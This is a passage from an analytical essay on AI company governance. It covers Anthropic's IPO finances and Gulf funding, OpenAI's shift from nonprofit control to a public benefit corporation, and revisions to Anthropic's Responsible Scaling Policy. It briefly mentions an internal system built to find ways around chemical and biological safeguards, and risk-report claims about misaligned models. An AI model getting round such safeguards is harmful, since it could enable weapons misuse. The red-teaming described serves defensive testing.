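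Many staff also hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. At the end of June, the outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion and an average purchase price of $2.89, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The company sold its shares to the public at $83. At that price, an employee with 100,000 options at the average purchase price had a paper gain of about $8 million, and every 1% move in the share price changed that gain by $83,000. This can affect how persuasive she finds the case for a looser release rule, even if she isn't greedy.

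The computing bill is far larger. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters like that would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due, and the company also has salaries to pay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could easily pay for the first year, but it would need to grow to pay for the later years.

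In a footnote, Hart and Zingales mention that a founder who wanted her successors to pursue profit could load the company with debt or tie managers' pay closely to profits. Anthropic has done something close to both, but it did so because it needed computers and engineers. Its purchase commitments are not loans, but according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, many of them require payment whether or not it uses the computers. A company that orders computers for the customers it expects to have in 2029 has in effect promised those customers' money to its suppliers. If the biggest customer available turns out to be one it had pledged to refuse, keeping the pledge will cost more than it would have before the order.

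Some of those suppliers are also owners. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. But Amazon and Google each account for only about an eighth of the total commitments, so neither has the hold over Anthropic that Microsoft once had over OpenAI. Altman told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off its servers. Anthropic's contracts run for seven to ten years, which presumably also makes it harder for a supplier to withdraw.

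Chip exports are a test of whether suppliers influence Anthropic's public positions. In 2025 the company defended strict limits on selling advanced chips abroad, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The National (2026). Both then bought shares in a $26 billion private sale that accompanied the listing. If Anthropic now softens its position without any new finding about the effects of exports, supplier pressure would be a plausible explanation.

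Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually, and each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares at the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing holders were selling 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times that number. At $83 a share, each founder made about $280 million before tax. The pledges reduce what a founder keeps when the share price rises, but they also give a generous founder an unselfish reason to want a higher price, because the charities will get more. The donations could make up for a harmful concession only if money can undo the harm, and money may do little once a model has helped someone build a weapon.

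### Paying people differently

The Harvard chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. An employee might receive more shares after three years without a serious accident and fewer if something goes wrong. This could work for problems that surface quickly, such as a biased model, but it would do little about a danger that takes ten years to appear. Few recruits would wait that long to be paid. Whoever measures safety would also control everyone's pay, so the chapter suggests using an outside referee.

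Another proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. Suppose conversion would give the lenders 10% of the company. A concession that triggered it and raised the company's value by 5% would leave the existing owners with 0.9 × 1.05 = 94.5% of what they had before, so they would lose money by pressing for it. The loan is a commitment device provided that someone independent decides when the founders have abandoned the mission. Lenders would be hard to find, because few people with billions to lend will accept a low return for the sake of a mission. OpenAI justified its move away from capped profits by saying that donations and capped returns could not cover its costs.

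Hart and Zingales favour letting shareholders vote on company policy, because shareholders who care about harm then count for as much as those who don't. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on social and environmental issues, some of it for actions that may lower a company's market value. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders on such issues. This structure protects the company's mission from shareholders who put profit first, but it also prevents other shareholders from using their votes to defend the mission.

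### Staff who protest and resign

AI staff often act against their financial interest, which is evidence against the idea that owning shares makes them push for profit. A group of people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, many OpenAI employees signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on the use of its models (Fortune, 2026). The value of their own shares does not easily explain why they backed a competitor's position.

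Employees risk little by signing a letter, though, while those who resign can lose millions of dollars. Most of Anthropic's newer stock awards vest over four years, so employees earn them gradually. Someone who receives a $4 million grant and leaves on principle after a year gives up about $3 million. If staff care about both money and the mission, we should expect many to sign letters and few to resign.

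Resignations can even speed up drift, because they leave fewer people to object to the next concession. Fast hiring has a similar effect. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five joined after 2024. Few of the 5,300 can have been there in March 2024, when the company reportedly ruled out Saudi money, so most know of that decision only secondhand, if at all.

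In April 2026 selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of Anthropic shares in an organised buyback. An engineer who already has several million dollars in the bank can better afford to resign over a broken promise than one whose wealth is all in unsold shares. Regular share sales might therefore make staff more independent, though everyone is also reminded what the shares are worth.

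The chapter is right that scarce staff have power, but it assumes too quickly that they will use it to push for profit. The open letters suggest that a laboratory that recruits people by promising to be careful could lose them if it stops. How much this restrains a laboratory depends on how many engineers would give up a large unvested grant over a weakened safety policy, and nobody has yet shown that.

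### Anthropic and Gulf money

Computing costs pushed Anthropic towards investors it had avoided. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Daily Sabah. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reported that Amodei sent staff a message about Gulf investment on July 20 of that year. The magazine WIRED obtained the message.

Amodei estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. That was about 12 times the 2025 loss. Without it, he wrote, staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder". He accepted that the money would enrich "dictators" and give them some soft power. To limit that influence, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", according to The American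 Bazaar. Presumably, the Gulf funds would get a return but no say in the company's decisions.

About six weeks later, Anthropic announced the first of the three rounds that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Gulf state funds as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. That may not be quite right, because UAE Perspectives traces the stake held by Abu Dhabi's MGX to an investment in 2024. If those shares came from the FTX sale, Anthropic received none of the money. In 2025, Anthropic began seeking Gulf investors itself.

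Company announcements don't reliably show who invested afterwards. In May 2026 Anthropic listed MGX among the significant investors in its latest round but not the Qatari fund QIA, which announced the same day that it had increased its stake (QIA, 2026). So even if no Saudi fund appears on such lists, the refusal of 2024 may no longer hold.

With hindsight, Anthropic may not have needed the Gulf money. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Other investors might have bought the same shares at a slightly lower price. But Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when the company was losing almost twice what it earned and had no guarantee that revenue would grow so quickly.

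A more lasting weakness of his reasoning is that it has no clear stopping point. If staying on the frontier justifies taking money from a dictator, it could also justify taking more of it or selling him the product, as long as the sum is large enough. The only limits he gives are "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", which outsiders cannot check without seeing the terms. "No bad person should ever benefit" was too strict a rule for any business that sells to the public, but a cap on the share that undemocratic governments may own, published in advance, would have been a workable replacement.

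Amodei also wrote that he wished the company were not in this position. Anthropic was like Hart and Zingales's small shareholder facing a bid. MGX had also invested in OpenAI, so if Anthropic had turned Gulf money away, more of it might have gone to a competitor. A refusal would have hurt Anthropic and done little to keep the Gulf governments out of AI. If every laboratory reasons this way, those governments could end up owning part of all of them, even if each laboratory would have voted against that outcome. The comparison helps explain Anthropic's choice, but it is imperfect because there are a handful of leading laboratories rather than a million, and a public refusal by one makes it more awkward for the others to accept.

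### Whether only government can change the incentives

In 2024, a year before the message leaked, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel argued that a big AI company cannot stay ethical under the industry's current incentives, and that only government can change those incentives.

The takeover model supports Samuel's view. Our shareholder sells to the bidder when she acts alone but votes against him when the vote binds everyone. A law would bind all companies in the same way. A laboratory could sincerely support a ban on investment by undemocratic governments and still take their money until the ban passed. Its preference may be the same in both cases, even if its behaviour looks hypocritical. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position on AI development, with the company willing to slow down only if the whole industry did. The Harvard chapter ends close to Samuel's view, warning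 that citizens who think AI is seriously dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

Hart and Zingales give the best reply in their answer to Friedman, who also wanted to leave such harms to government. They have little faith in the political process. Some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into law, and US courts have put others beyond the reach of legislators. Where political change is hard to achieve, Hart and Zingales regard action by companies as a "reasonable substitute". AI adds a further difficulty, because the government may be the customer asking a company to drop a commitment, as the Pentagon was in its dispute with Anthropic.

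Companies also help shape the laws that bind them. A company whose owners, staff and suppliers all gain from weak rules will probably lobby for them, and legislators who rely on its expertise may listen. So even someone who agrees with Samuel has a reason to care how AI companies pay their engineers and who sits on their boards.

Her argument is strongest for costs that every competitor has to bear. Founders with a majority of the votes can ignore an angry shareholder, but they still have to pay for data centres, and a company that spends far less than its rivals will fall behind. The argument is much weaker for promises that cost a company little to keep. Qatar's fund was one of more than a dozen significant investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and the company could probably have turned it away without falling behind its rivals.

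## OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control, 2015 to 2026

An AI company gives up far more by keeping a promise of nonprofit control than by turning away one Qatari fund. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity whose founders planned to operate without investors. Over the next ten years it took on investors, removed the limits on their profits and tried to end the charity's control of the business. It published a reason for each step, but it only partly succeeded in ending the charity's control.

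### From charity to capped profits

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, because they thought progress depended more on good researchers than on supercomputers.

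According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that better models would need far more computing power. They estimated they would have to raise about $10 billion, roughly 73 times the cash donations, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

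In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the cap rise.

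Investors and employees signed documents, headed by a large purple warning box, that put the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their returns. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These terms were a serious commitment device, but OpenAI also reserved the right to change the structure "as the world changes", provided it kept to the mission.

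The same announcement said, less firmly, that OpenAI would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. But it built its first product about a year later, in 2020. It later said that it could not raise more capital without showing that the technology could earn revenue. OpenAI broke no commitment by doing this, since it had expressed only a belief and a hope.

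Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion in total by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. It got no seat on the nonprofit's board, but it became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's computing power and built OpenAI's technology into its own products.

### The board fires Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision; the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was back within five days, as Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts, and all but one of the directors who had fired him soon left the board.

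The board had the legal power to fire the chief executive, and no investor could outvote it. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology, and it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman.

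The directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they had no way to make the staff stay. If they had refused to reinstate him, most employees might have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them, and the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company. If they reinstated him, they would lose their seats, but the nonprofit would still control a working laboratory, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to do it.

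Employees also had less to lose by threatening to leave as more of them joined in. An engineer who resigns alone gives up her unvested shares. Once 700 colleagues have said they will leave, her shares will be worth little even if she stays, and Microsoft has a job for her. She might sign for those reasons alone, whatever she thinks of Altman.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames superstakeholders for Altman's return and treats it as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that the directors did too much. They define "mission guardians" as people who can put a mission above profit and whom investors did not choose. In their account, OpenAI's guardians nearly wiped out the investors and damaged their own cause, because the most safety-minded researchers eventually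 left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

It is unclear whether the directors were choosing safety over profit. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, reported in March 2024 that the board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. The two explanations are compatible, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety.

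Fried and Reiter are right that the attempt backfired, but it did so because the directors' power was much weaker than it looked. That explanation is closer to the chapter's view than to theirs. The directors also explained so little that staff had hardly any reason to side with them. A better-prepared board might have done better with the same legal powers.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

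In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* reports that the money would become debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit business within two years. This condition would penalise OpenAI for keeping its old structure.

That December OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation to run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at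 OpenAI, warned that the business might become a "normal company".

A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice said more bluntly in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the decision followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI was still telling California, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus.

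OpenAI did remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but that also means a cap of 100 times their investment would have cost the first investors little. Removing the caps mattered most to later investors, whose returns were capped at single-digit multiples, which a fast-growing company could reach much sooner.

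OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), he argued that the foundation would have more to give away as the business grew.

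Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the plan, compares the three arrangements in detail. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit | The company's own board | Nonprofit appoints the company's directors and must approve safety decisions |
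| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The coalition considered the result substantially better than the plan but significantly worse than the old structure. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a 26% stake was a fair price for the profits above the caps, because the company has not published the caps.

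The right to more shares takes effect if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Starting from the closing valuation of about $500 billion, and ignoring any new shares, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The coalition worries that this gives the foundation, whose safety committee can stop a release, a reason to favour speed.

### What the attorneys general required

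State attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which OpenAI says are all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California each agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to the conversion.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the foundation alone appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director.

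The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. A San Francisco court would settle disputes. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

The agreement still leaves several ways for the foundation's control to weaken. Its powers last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. California would get three weeks' notice but no automatic veto. Outside safety and security, directors can weigh profit against the mission, including in decisions about lobbying, which the coalition regrets. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote. If the foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal,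 about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, but that protection shrinks if OpenAI dilutes the foundation's stake by issuing new shares.

The bigger weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the conversion, seven of the foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company. OpenAI had a year to add a second director who served only on the foundation's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. By then the foundation had 11 directors, so nine still served on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

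A director in this position has to judge, as a trustee of the charity, decisions he helped make for the company. The agreement also requires annual training on conflicting duties, but this seems a weak remedy. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which gives today's directors little encouragement to try again.

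The foundation's rights and shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly 0.025% of its assets. The comparison is a little unfair, since the conversion happened in late October and a charity needs time to turn shares into grants. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for reducing the risks of AI, but the original announcement gave no timetable.

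### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's mission and enriching themselves at its expense. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 with a nine-person advisory jury, whose verdict the judge was free to reject.

On May 18 the jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case (WMOT, 2026). Musk had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

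Time limits on lawsuits can make gradual erosion hard to challenge. A donor might reasonably accept the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, since it still put the mission first, and sue only when a later change seemed to go too far. A court may then decide that he should have sued over an earlier change. The attorneys general do not depend on a donor's lawsuit, which is one reason their agreements matter more than Musk's case.

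### Smaller promises

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Later accounts, including The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, shorten this to 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much bigger promise. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and 1,000 later, the team would get 20 under the original wording and 200 under the shortened one.

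The team apparently did not get even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had published no schedule for meeting the pledge, and nobody outside the company was in a position to check it. Managers could find a sensible reason each month to give the chips to a product with customers waiting.

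The same month, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within about a week, OpenAI had dropped the terms and begun releasing former employees from them.

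The company gave these terms up quickly, perhaps because it lost little by doing so and keeping them would have hurt recruitment. While they lasted, the terms suppressed the sort of evidence that shows whether a company is drifting from its commitments, because staff who leave over a broken promise are often the only people who can describe it.

Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT, saying the revenue would let more people use it. It promised to label the advertisements, to keep them from influencing answers and to keep conversations private from advertisers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at the company, resigned as the tests began in February. She wrote in The New York Times that the first advertisements would probably follow those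 rules, but that later ones might not, because the company was creating a strong financial incentive to break them.

Hitzig makes a slippery-slope argument and states its mechanism. Outsiders can test the argument by comparing later versions of the advertising rules with those of January 2026 to see whether any exceptions grow with the revenue.

OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. The Conversation found that the filing for 2023 included the phrase "safely benefits humanity" and that the filing for 2024 omitted "safely". The edit may have no legal effect, because in its agreement with California OpenAI kept the mission as written in its certificate of incorporation. But it resembles the silent revisions Zhu looked for in safety policies, because it was small and OpenAI did not draw attention to it.

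In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). This is a respectable reason, because safety staff who work on a model from the start can change how it is built, when just before launch they can do little except delay it.

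Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. Chen also takes the faster releases for granted, although OpenAI decides how quickly it releases products. Soon afterwards, the company split up its preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. By August, the company's head of ethics, its former head of mission alignment and another former leader of its safety teams had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

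OpenAI had not promised to keep separate safety teams forever, and people leave for many reasons. The reorganisation could still affect its promise of nonprofit control. The foundation's committee can stop a release, but its members work part-time and must rely on safety staff for much of the information they need to decide when to do so. Those staff now report to the people building the models.

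### Need for money and earlier concessions

OpenAI defends this history by arguing that the mission required the money. If AGI costs hundreds of billions of dollars, a charity funded by donations will have little influence over how anyone builds it. OpenAI also counts its products as part of the benefit it promised. By December 2024, more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying.

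This defence is strongest for the 2019 subsidiary. In May 2018, OpenAI researchers published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. Someone with no money at stake could have read it and agreed that donations would not be enough. That makes the subsidiary look more like learning than erosion, especially as OpenAI kept the mission first and capped the profits.

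It is harder to say whether the mission required OpenAI to stay in the race. The stated aim is for AGI to benefit humanity, and the Charter allows for another organisation to build it. A supporter would say that a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence its rivals, while a critic would say that OpenAI's success drew in competitors and investment and made everyone less careful. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its progress had helped create "vibrant competition", which it welcomed.

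The need for capital plausibly explains Microsoft's role, the advertisements and the end of the profit caps, but not why departing employees had to keep quiet. Raising money also did not require an end to nonprofit control. Two months after the 2025 conversion, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, even though the foundation appoints the company's directors. Investors were evidently willing to accept the foundation's control in return for uncapped shares.

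Earlier concessions also made later ones more likely by changing who held power. The 2019 subsidiary gave staff shares and brought in Microsoft, and four years later staff and Microsoft forced the board to take Altman back. The directors who then took over proposed the 2024 plan. The old directors might have proposed it too, since they would have faced the same bills, but they had shown they were willing to defy investors. By December 2024 the company had $6.6 billion in funding that would turn into debt if it kept its old structure. Volokh describes causal links of this kind, and here they operated alongside the pressure to raise money.

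No leading AI company began as a charity and refused to add a for-profit arm, so there is no comparison to show whether OpenAI's structure resulted from its earlier concessions or from the cost of computing. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, though it never had a nonprofit parent, which suggests that the cost of computing would have pushed OpenAI towards a similar structure whatever it had conceded before.

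OpenAI needed at least as much money in May 2025 as it had the previous December, yet it gave up the most important part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control. Investors and the company could have agreed to cancel the documents with the purple boxes, but they could not remove the authority of the attorneys general, who oversaw OpenAI because its founders had registered it as a charity in 2015.

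## The promise to pause: Anthropic's policy and its rivals'

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew this pause commitment, its best-known safety promise, in February 2026. The withdrawal needed only the approval of Anthropic's own board, whereas OpenAI could not complete its conversion until two attorneys general agreed not to object. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model even though no clear rule required it to.

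### The rule in versions 1.0 to 2.2

The promise was part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what such powerful models would need.

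Anthropic's policy was to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. The original wording was less direct, saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later used firmer wording in the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

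Three revisions, listed in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), kept that rule but changed the details around it. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a written case that a model was still well short of a danger threshold. It also extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline had forced teams to test often instead of well. It added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. On its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

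Much of this looks like learning. Anthropic drew its reasons from a year of running the tests, and one of the changes added a danger to look for. But the revision also replaced fixed numbers with the company's judgement, which made it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic had to stop.

In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In version 2.2, two months later, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by bypassing its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into force and had to meet it.

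The change in version 2.1 may have mattered most. ASL-4 was still largely undefined in 2026, when Anthropic cited the difficulty of meeting the higher levels as a reason to withdraw the rule. If Anthropic had already published a precise ASL-4 standard, it would have had to name the parts it could not meet. The earlier concession may therefore have made the larger one easier, though Anthropic would have faced the same rivals either way.

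### What replaced the rule

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on February 24, 2026, in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry were demanding. For example, a developer whose models could automate AI research should show that even its own chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

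| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | Safeguards are not ready for the model's abilities | A highly capable model, plus strong evidence about rivals |
| When work resumes | When the safeguards are ready | When the safeguards are ready, or when Anthropic loses its lead |
| Future safeguards | Requirements | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself |
| Explanation to the public | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk, with outside review in some cases |

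Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models. These were originally defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

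Neither duty applies in a close race where one rival is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic has five such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of showing that its models are safe. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least one competitor fails to show this, which releases Anthropic from the duty to match the rest.

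The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This check is useful because that argument is the easiest excuse for going ahead. The board can also change the whole policy after consulting the trust, but it does not need the trust's consent.

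Anthropic replaced the requirements for future safeguards with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. That result was measurable, but another goal was only to launch ambitious security research projects, which a company can do without becoming more secure. Anthropic keeps old goals online, so readers can at least see whether it has made them easier.

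Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Under the old policy, a reader could ask whether a required safeguard was in place. A Risk Report contains far more information, but the reader has to judge a long argument. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes eight linked claims about misaligned models alone, ranging from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely".

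Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changes went in both directions:

- The trust gained the right to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.
- The company had to disclose that it had removed material from a public report.
- At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, would see the unredacted report. With 5,300 employees by September, the minimum was under 4% of them.
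- The threshold for new biological weapons covered smaller catastrophes than before, but only if a model could replace a scarce expert, where previously significant help had been enough.

The last of these counts as a weakening under the strict rule in *Silent Revision*. Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy did not cover, which left it free to pause but did not require it to.

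### Exceptions for careless rivals

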